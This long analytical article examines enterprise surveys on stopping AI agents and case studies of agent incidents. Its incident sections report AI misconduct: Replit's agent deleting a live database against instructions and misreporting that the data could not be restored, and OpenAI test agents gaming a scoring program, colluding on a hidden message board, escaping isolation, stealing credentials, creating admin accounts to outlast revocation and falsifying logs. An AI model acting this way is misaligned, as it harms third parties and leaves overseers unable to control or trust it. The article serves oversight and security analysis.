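NewCore (2026), an identity company, announced the survey results on 8 December. Agents are hard to control partly because they use borrowed credentials. At most of the companies, an agent can sign in as the employee it works for, and most use at least three sign-in methods at once. An invoice agent might have its own account for email, a clerk's login for the payment system and a shared key for the order database. An administrator would have to deal with all three to stop it. Only a third of the companies limit an agent's permissions to the task it is doing.

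Gather also asked the leaders which actions their agents could take without a person's approval and, a few minutes later, which should need it. Half named at least one of the same actions in both answers, so they were letting their agents do something they thought a person should approve. NewCore's chief executive blames the technology, saying that most controls can only allow or block an action. But ServiceNow and OpenAI sell agents that can request approval before acting, so some of these companies may have this option but not use it.

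If Gather had picked its respondents at random, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Zorz gives rounded results and doesn't explain how Gather found the leaders, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Respondents may also have understood "a single move" differently. One administrator with a "Disable" button might answer yes, while another with the same button might answer no, knowing that the payment system will accept the agent's token for another hour. Companies that understand their systems well could therefore look worse in the results.

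### Why owners and off switches go together

Companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step kill switch. NewCore's chief executive argues that when the identity provider records the owner as part of the agent's identity, shutting the agent down takes one action and everyone knows whom to call. Recording the owner would save time, but it doesn't by itself cancel the agent's access tokens.

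Chance probably doesn't explain the link. Zorz doesn't give the group sizes, but if 60 of the 214 companies had an owner for every agent, the reported results would mean that about 38 of those 60 had a one-step switch, compared with 33 of the other 154. With random samples of that size, the true ratio of the two rates would probably be between two and four.

Zorz points out that the survey can't show whether companies assigned owners or set up kill switches first. A company that sets up a kill switch has to list its agents, and it might assign owners while doing so. A company could also get both by buying one product. Moving its agents to Microsoft Entra, for example, would give it named sponsors and a kill switch.

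The number of agents could matter even more. A company with five agents can easily name an owner for each and shut them all down from one screen. The hypothetical figures below cover 200 companies, half with few agents and half with many.

| | Owner for every agent | Of these, with a switch | No owner for some agents | Of these, with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few agents | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
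| Many agents | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| All companies | 100 | 49 | 100 | 16 |

In this example, giving every agent an owner makes no difference to whether a company has a kill switch. Whether or not every agent has an owner, 60 percent of companies with few agents have a switch, and 5 percent of companies with many agents do. Yet across all 200 companies, those where every agent has an owner are three times as likely to have a switch, and about a third of all companies have one. Both figures are close to Gather's results.

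The way leaders answer surveys could also strengthen the link. A leader who thinks well of the company may say yes to both questions, and one who doesn't know about unapproved agents can honestly say that every agent has an owner. Gather could test some of these explanations by comparing companies with similar numbers of agents, or by surveying the same companies again after some have assigned owners.

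Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security chiefs completed in June, shows a similar pattern. Half of the companies with "advanced" governance could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26 percent of all companies. Okta concludes that better governance makes rogue agents easier to stop. But the security chiefs rated their own companies, and the description of "advanced" already included automated, real-time access controls, so the comparison is partly circular. More surprisingly, half of the companies claiming these real-time controls couldn't revoke access within minutes.

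The accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and linked agent controls to cost savings (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). Only 6 percent, or about 105 organizations, had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. Well-run organizations might have both better controls and lower costs without one causing the other.

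### Agents the security team didn't know about

Most leaders in Gather's survey were confident they could list every agent in their company. But 60 percent of those confident leaders had found an agent in the past year that the security team hadn't approved or didn't know about.

Their confidence may still have been justified. A company might have bought a discovery tool in March, found 30 unknown agents and registered them all by November. Its leader would have good reason to feel confident. A company that never looked for unknown agents would have none to report.

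The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that publishes research and training on cloud security, found something similar in a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the past year, 82 percent had discovered previously unknown agents, and half of those respondents had done so more than once. Yet 68 percent reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. The two shares add up to 150 percent, so at least 50 percent of respondents must have given both answers. This means at least 73 percent of the confident respondents had found an unknown agent, compared with 60 percent in Gather's survey.

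The definitions differ enough to account for that gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82 percent of respondents discovered at least one unknown "AI agent or workflow". They most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments, so some may have been little more than scripts. Gather's definition is wider in another way, since it includes agents that the security team knew about but hadn't approved.

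The respondents had already discovered the agents they reported, so the data don't support the headline of the alliance's announcement, which describes 82 percent of enterprises as having unknown agents. Other agents probably remain undiscovered, but no survey of security staff can count them.

In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 90 percent of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools, while 52 percent of knowledge workers had used an AI tool at work without approval. Okta calls the executives overconfident, and some surely are. But the workers didn't necessarily work for the same companies as the executives, and an unapproved tool could be a chatbot rather than an agent.

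### Okta's 92 percent, and a 22 percent that isn't Okta's

*AI Agents at Work 2026* is also the source of an often-quoted figure for how common agents are. In March 2026, 92 percent of 292 executives said that their organizations used agents, with 58 percent describing the use as widespread and 35 percent as moderate. (The two shares add up to 93, presumably because of rounding.)

The question defined agents fairly strictly, as autonomous systems that can make decisions and act without human intervention, but gave Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Einstein and GitHub Copilot as examples. Many employees use those products to draft text or suggest code, so an executive whose staff did only that could reasonably have answered yes. The sample also overrepresented companies that use AI, because 91 percent of the executives led or oversaw teams responsible for AI. KPMG's first-quarter survey, which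 used a different question, found that only 14 percent of businesses were deploying agents.

Enterprise DNA credits Okta with a second figure, that only 22 percent of enterprises treat agents as "independent, identity-bearing entities", but neither of Okta's 2026 survey reports includes it. Enterprise DNA also credits Okta with finding that 88 percent of organizations had suspected or confirmed agent security incidents. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* attributes that figure to Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The 22 percent probably comes from Gravitee too.

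Sources disagree about the size of the Gravitee survey. OODA Loop reports 919 executives and practitioners, while Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* reports 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents. Gravitee may have combined several groups of respondents or published two sets of results.

In a newer Gravitee survey, 17 percent of organizations gave every agent its own identity, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This doesn't show a decline from 22 percent, because the earlier figure was the share of organizations that treat agents as independent entities. A company that has given identities to 38 of its 40 agents could be counted in the 22 percent but not in the 17 percent.

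Okta claims on a product page that 80 percent of organizations have experienced unintended agent behavior, but it gives two different sources for the figure. A footnote credits an article in *The Times*, while an asterisk further down the page points to Okta's own 2025 survey. A buyer would have trouble finding out how many people answered the question or what counted as unintended.

### From 41 to 99 percent with an incident

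Livingston reports that an AI agent has led to a security incident at 41 percent of organizations, which is among the lowest published incident rates. The article's summary doesn't name the survey or give its sample size or period. The figure is easy to confuse with the 41 percent from EY's survey, which appeared within a week of it and is the share of organizations that let agents make or approve important business decisions.

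Other surveys found higher rates, largely because they counted more kinds of events. Gravitee's November survey, which included privacy incidents, found a rate of 52 percent. Okta's survey of executives found 58 percent, but it covered any AI-related security issue or close call, so an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot would count.

Reported incident rates are much higher when surveys count suspected incidents. Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* found that 35 percent of organizations had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24 percent suspected one. Its headline figure of three in five combines the two groups. Gravitee's 88 percent also included suspected incidents, so its later 52 percent doesn't show that agents became safer.

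Counting near misses raises the rate further. EY reports that 99 percent of organizations had at least one agent problem or near miss that needed someone to intervene. This might include an employee correcting an error in an agent's draft email before sending it.

The choice of respondents can also raise the reported incident rate. Economist Enterprise, with support from the data security company Rubrik, found that 98 percent of organizations had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident. All of the more than 800 respondents already ran agents in live systems, AAP reports. Companies with no agents can't have an agent incident, so including them would have lowered the rate.

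Surveys of incidents involving agents can conflict even when the same organization publishes them. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys five days apart that asked about such incidents in the past year. The one for Token Security found a rate of 65 percent, and the one for Zenity found 47 percent. The samples or the exact wording may explain the 18-point difference. The Zenity survey also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 percent of organizations (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

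A high incident rate doesn't necessarily mean weak controls. In Gravitee's November survey, financial companies had comparatively strong controls but the highest incident rate, 66 percent. They may attract more attacks or use agents for riskier work. They may also notice more of their agent incidents, since a company that can't tell its agents from its employees will attribute some of those incidents to people.

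### Policies that nobody enforces

Surveys find large gaps between companies' policies for their agents and the enforcement of those policies. The identity security company Delinea found that 99.7 percent of organizations had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access, but only about 51 percent checked access against it in real time, according to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026). In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, described in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94 percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent had made sure of this.

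*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84 percent claimed visibility into how AI systems reach data, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers could be true, since a company might know which systems its agents use without recording what they do there. A vendor could publish either figure as the share of companies with "visibility".

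When the same respondents had to choose their two main controls for AI, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the smallest share for any option. Yet most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. An executive at the security company Illumio suggested that companies put off setting limits until they understand an agent better, and then rarely set them.

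### How long companies say a stop would take

Gravitee found that only 6 percent of organizations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. But 26 percent of the security chiefs Okta surveyed said they could do it within minutes.

Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. If both samples were random, Gravitee's figure would have a margin of error of about two points and Okta's about five. Okta asked security chiefs, who were partly grading their own departments, while Gravitee asked senior technology leaders. The respondents may also have measured the time from different starting points. A leader who includes the time to notice a rogue agent will give a much longer answer than one who counts from the decision to stop it.

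Companies seem to take a long time to detect and respond to problems. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Trellix, a security company, surveyed 600 security chiefs and found that detection and response together averaged 15 hours. The alliance's survey for Zenity also found that they took hours or even days.

Okta also reports that 55 percent of companies could revoke access "within hours", but its wording leaves unclear whether this includes the 26 percent that need only minutes. If it does, nearly half of companies would take longer or couldn't do it at all; otherwise, 81 percent could do it within hours. Only 5 percent said they couldn't identify or stop rogue agents.

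A company may also be able to stop one kind of activity faster than another. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that 21 percent of enterprises cannot stop a runaway agent's spending in real time. A spending cap on an AI model account might limit the bill but leave the agent with access to the payment system.

In the alliance's survey for Token Security, just 11 percent of companies automatically block an action that exceeds an agent's scope, while 38 percent require human approval and 24 percent require only a log entry.

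### The main surveys compared

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewCore | November 2026 | 214 leaders | Can the company cut off an agent in one step? | About a third can |
| Okta | March 2026 | 292 executives | How widely does the organization use agents? | 92% widely or moderately |
| Okta | June 2026 | 306 security chiefs | How fast can the company revoke an agent's access? | 26% within minutes |
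| Token Security, with the Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Has the organization discovered unknown agents in the past year? | 82% have |
| Gravitee, reported by DIGIT | Published November 2026 | 900 technology leaders | Can the organization revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour? | 6% can |
| Cequence, reported by SecureWorld | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Does the organization enforce the least access agents need? | 33% do |
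| EY | Published December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Do monitoring, detection and recovery cover most or all agents? | 6% have this |
| Not named in Livingston's summary | Published December 2026 | Not given | Has an agent led to a security incident? | 41% |

The questions in the table are paraphrases, except that Okta published its exact wording for the 92 percent.

### Sponsors and samples

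Most of these sponsors sell products meant to fix the problems their surveys measured. Token Security, for example, sells software that finds agents and manages their access, and its survey found that companies had unknown agents and managed agents' access poorly. The company paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the alliance's analysts, but only the analysts analyzed the answers, so the company had more opportunity to bias the questions than the analysis.

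Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* used a double-blind survey, which normally means that respondents didn't know who was paying for it and Okta didn't know who was answering. Blinding makes respondents less likely to give answers that please the sponsor, but it doesn't affect which results Okta emphasizes, and the report recommends Okta's products as part of the solution.

The sponsors' explanations also tend to match their products. NewCore's chief executive called the missing approval rules a technological gap and recommended giving every agent an identity with an owner. Gravitee's chief executive said of similar weaknesses, "That is not a technology gap. It is an accountability gap". Both could be partly right, but neither survey tested these explanations.

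Respondents often have to decide for themselves what an agent is. In a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance asked organizations how many agents they had. 58 percent estimated between one and 100, and the alliance thought the answers reflected confusion about the term. Future surveys may not be clearer. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire that was online in November, defines agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which would include a nightly backup program.

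A bias toward alarming results makes some findings more doubtful than others. Sponsors have little reason to exaggerate how many companies can already stop an agent, so when 94 percent of respondents are confident but far fewer have the control, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. The incident rates are more doubtful, because vendors benefit when they are high and can raise them by counting near misses as incidents.

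### Switches that nobody has tested

None of these surveys appears to have asked whether the company had rehearsed stopping an agent. A respondent who reports having a kill switch may never have used it and may only have read the vendor's description. Another may have disabled an agent once and watched it disappear from the list of active agents. Neither would know from this whether the payment system still accepted the agent's token, or whether the agent had a second key.

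Gravitee's November survey comes closest to measuring companies' control of their agents, because it asked about real emergencies. It found that 58 percent of organizations had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 6 percent of all respondents could do so within an hour. Even if that entire 6 percent came from the organizations that had revoked access in an incident, about nine in ten of those organizations couldn't do it within an hour. Their answers are probably more reliable than those of leaders who have only seen a kill switch demonstrated.

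The 58 percent is higher than the 52 percent who had an agent-related incident in the past year. Some respondents may have been describing older incidents, or times when they cut off a healthy agent as a precaution during an attack that began elsewhere. DIGIT's account doesn't include how long the stops took or whether the agents lost all their access. It reports that 17 percent of organizations changed nothing afterwards.

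A survey could get better evidence by asking when the company last stopped a running agent on purpose, how many minutes passed before every connected system refused the agent's requests, and who checked. Many respondents would have to say they had never tried to stop one.

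## What incidents show about the controls

Much of the evidence on how the controls work outside a laboratory comes from incidents. The five below had different causes. Replit's coding agent made a mistake. Attackers hijacked an AI tool at Binance, and others stole the access tokens of a chat agent called Drift. In two intrusions in July 2026, OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that nobody had intended.

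### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and recovered the records. He still lost time and some confidence in the product. The public record doesn't show which account the agent used to reach the database or how long the data was missing.

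A kill switch would not have helped, because the agent finished the deletion before anyone knew about it. A separate identity would have shown that the agent made the deletion but would not have prevented it. The agent had permission to delete live data, and Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction that the model could fail to follow.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced changes. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and promised to make backups easier to restore and to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Separate databases would have prevented this deletion, as long as the agent could not access the live one.

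### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

*Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed tampered software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. Workbrew, which sells controls on software installation, says in its post *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026) that the team followed protocol. But the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and his colleagues' names, and revoking his access could not undo that.

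In September, the attackers used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over two other engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token for deploying software. On the day of the theft, they used his stolen credentials to run a program that reached the service that signs Binance's wallet transactions.

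Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Of the other steps he said, "None of it required a model." Binance's preliminary findings, as published accounts describe them, leave out what the tool was, whose identity it used, what it had permission to do and how the attackers misused it. The tool may not have been an agent.

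This makes it hard to judge whether an agent identity would have helped. If the tool could reach several engineers' computers, a narrower role might have blocked that route, but the attackers already controlled one company computer and could have looked for another route. There is a stronger case for limiting the deployment token, whose permission Segal calls too broad. Requiring a second person to approve any new software near the wallets would have given Binance another chance to catch the attack. Making the token expire sooner would probably have helped less, since attackers who control an engineer's computer may be able to renew it.

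#### A stop that missed part of the theft

The first transfers took four minutes, from 20:05 to 20:09 UTC. Binance noticed the unusual movements and suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had given themselves authority to move funds outside the normal withdrawal system, and Binance had to develop a special procedure to revoke it. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance finished revoking the authority over one of the wallets at 00:10, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

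The revocation came 14 minutes after the last theft and more than four hours after the first. A kill switch for the AI tool might have helped on 20 October, if anyone had noticed the misuse. The published timeline gives no sign that the attackers still needed the tool nine days later.

Two other companies, Tether and Circle, stopped part of the money by freezing more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Both issue digital currencies tied to the dollar and keep control over them that the attackers couldn't override, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer that could do the same.

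Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published about two hours after the revocation, put the frozen amount at about $3 billion. Radar Digital later put it at $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. Binance has promised to cover its users' losses, so it bears the cost of any money that isn't recovered.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and the affected wallet systems. It also retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

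### Drift's stolen tokens

The clearest example of token revocation ending an attack is from August 2025. Attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Drift talks to visitors on its customers' websites and uses the tokens to pass the visitors' details to systems such as Salesforce. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers used the stolen tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, and estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

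On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. This cut off the attackers in one step and didn't lock out any employees, because the tokens belonged to the Drift connection, not to anyone's login. But the revocation came 12 days after the thefts began, and the attackers kept the data they had copied. That data included passwords and keys that customers had pasted into support requests, so those customers had more credentials to replace.

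Okta, one of the targets, reported that attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity products, but any Salesforce customer could use this setting, and it worked without anyone noticing the attack first.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The incident shows how a large organization noticed and stopped a large group of agents. It isn't evidence of how often office agents that process invoices misbehave, because they work under very different conditions.

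Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing the agents' behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

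These agents were trying to get a passing score. Nobody had hijacked them, and they hadn't misunderstood a command. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead of solving the tasks, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

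#### Whose identity the agents used

OpenAI had given many of its test programs one shared credential for a store of software packages. At first, the agents built their message board using only the access this credential allowed. They later exploited flaws in the store to get more access and reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Once inside Hugging Face, they collected some of the company's own credentials.

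Separate identities would have made it easier for OpenAI to trace each agent's use of the package store. They wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's identity system had no control over other people's credentials.

Permission limits blocked some actions. One agent got a temporary credential for a Hugging Face server and tried to use it to read secrets across a wider group of machines, but the credential didn't allow this. Other agents found stronger credentials and used them to read such secrets.

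#### Warnings, revocation and a second break-out

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to the agents' activity, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
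| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and expand their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and stops the tests |

OpenAI's staff noticed the earlier activity on 27 June and cut off access on 5 July. Most of those eight days count as time to decide in the delay formula. The responders already knew that agents were using the package store to communicate, but the people leading incident response didn't see its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

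The revocation on 5 July was more thorough than a single "Disable" button. OpenAI rebuilt the package store, removed the shared credential from new test programs and blocked the known flaw. Yet agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Revoking a credential doesn't change what a model has learned to try, and OpenAI had trained some of these agents while earlier ones were using the first message board.

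Parts of the repair held longer. On 9 July, agents tried and failed to regain administrator rights over the package store, but four days later they obtained the means to do so.

#### How the attack ended

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they broke in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended together early on 12 July, but they don't know why, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Hugging Face's defenders. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI decided to stop the tests.

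The agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. That is less than the 15 hours that security chiefs in Trellix's survey reported taking, on average, to detect and respond to an incident.

Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced two when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, but it couldn't take back data that agents had copied. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data, partly encrypted, in public ones.

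Instructions to the model might have reduced the number of attackers. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its commercial products could cut agents' tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. Seven agents might have achieved much less, since the larger group relied on sharing discoveries, but some successes needed only one agent to find a way in.

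### The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems

A separate intrusion finally brought a full response. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to issue themselves new administrator access. That day, OpenAI's agents also gained control of part of its cloud systems and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

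A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests from accounts linked to the package store. This is the best evidence among these incidents that identity records can help a company notice a problem. The accounts belonged to a service, not to individual agents, but their normal behavior was predictable enough for the change to stand out.

The response took about a day to begin and much longer to complete. Early on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and it removed six programs and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work by that family of internal models, but it then found another version and stopped it on 29 July.

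Disabling the original agents' credentials would not have been enough, because agents could use the stolen keys to create new credentials. The 22 extra accounts show why a company has to disable the identity an agent started with and also search for any others it created.

OpenAI says it found no effect on customer data or its products. It is now building a tool to halt tests by type of agent, task or program. Under its new procedure, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, and OpenAI is working on a way to terminate it automatically if nobody responds.

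An hour would be a large improvement on the eight days between the first alert and the first revocation, but these are targets, not measured times. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, so the evidence on all three comes from OpenAI.

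### Switches that an agent can't reach

In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A company therefore shouldn't depend on an agent's cooperation to stop it, even if most agents would cooperate.

A kill switch in the agent's own software is better than an instruction like Lemkin's freeze, but an agent that can change that software might disable the switch by accident or on purpose. The switch is safest in a system where the agent has no administrator rights, such as the identity provider, the network or the platform that runs its program. An invoice agent that could manage accounts in the identity provider, for example, could create a second identity before anyone disabled its first.

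OpenAI's agents collected administrator rights because these helped with their tasks. They could have used the same rights to undo a kill switch inside the package store, even without setting out to resist a shutdown. OpenAI is now adding controls meant to keep programs from changing their own network limits.

Logs need the same protection. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts they evaluated, where the command shown wasn't the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if a separate system recorded the real commands, but an investigator with only the agent's own account would have been misled.

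### The incidents compared by control

| Incident | Separate agent identity | Narrower permissions | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (mistake) | Would have labeled the deletion but not prevented it | Would have prevented it | Too late to help |
| Binance (hijacked tool) | Unclear, because the tool's identity is unknown | Would probably have made the theft harder | Might have helped nine days before the theft |
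| Drift (stolen tokens) | Made it possible to revoke Drift's access alone | A network limit protected Okta | Ended the access after 12 days |
| Hugging Face (unintended goal) | Would have helped OpenAI trace the agents | Blocked one route to more secrets | Could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had kept the tests stopped |
| OpenAI's systems (unintended goal) | Service accounts helped reveal the intrusion | Would probably have slowed the agents | Worked only together with new keys and the removal of extra accounts |

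Permissions have the strongest record in these incidents, largely because they work before anyone notices a problem. Okta's network limit blocked an action without an alarm or a decision, and permissions stopped an attempt to read Hugging Face's wider secrets in the same way. But an agent's permissions can't help when it obtains a more powerful credential. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching the credentials and machine identities that turn an initial entry into a serious breach, advice that applies equally to human attackers.

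The right kind of stop also depends on the type of problem. Replit's agent would have been safe to restart once it had a good backup and a limit on what it could delete. A company can restart a hijacked tool after removing the attacker and replacing the stolen credentials. An agent that pursues an unintended goal may try again with a clean account, as OpenAI's agents did after 5 July, so restoring it safely requires changing the model, its task or its surroundings.

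### Why successful stops rarely appear in the record

Companies seldom disclose emergencies that ended well. If an administrator disables an invoice agent after one wrong payment and the bank returns the money, the company has little reason to tell anyone, whereas a theft of $6.34 billion is impossible to hide. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

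Selective reporting can make the controls look much worse than they are. Suppose companies have 1,000 agent emergencies in a year and stop 900 of them before serious harm. If they publish 1 percent of the successful stops and half of the failures, the public record will contain 9 successes and 50 failures. The controls would appear to fail in about 85 percent of cases, when the true share is 10 percent.

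Gravitee's survey suggests that most organizations that cut off an agent don't publicize it. In the survey, 58 percent of organizations had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, which would be about 520 of the 900 respondents. Very few of them can have published an account of when they noticed the problem, what they switched off and how much damage they avoided. None of the documented 2026 cases examined here shows a vendor's agent kill switch limiting the damage at an ordinary company.

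Some failures are missing from the record too, because companies may blame an employee for an agent's mistake or never notice a series of small thefts. If many are missing, the controls could be worse than the published cases suggest. The incidents can show how a control fails or succeeds, but not how often it does.

The organizations that had the incidents also control much of the evidence. Binance's findings are preliminary, and the company has hired outside experts to review them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers also acknowledge considering how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

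METR has since called for independent investigations of serious agent incidents, according to The Decoder. These would establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could do narrower ones first to publish the basic facts sooner.
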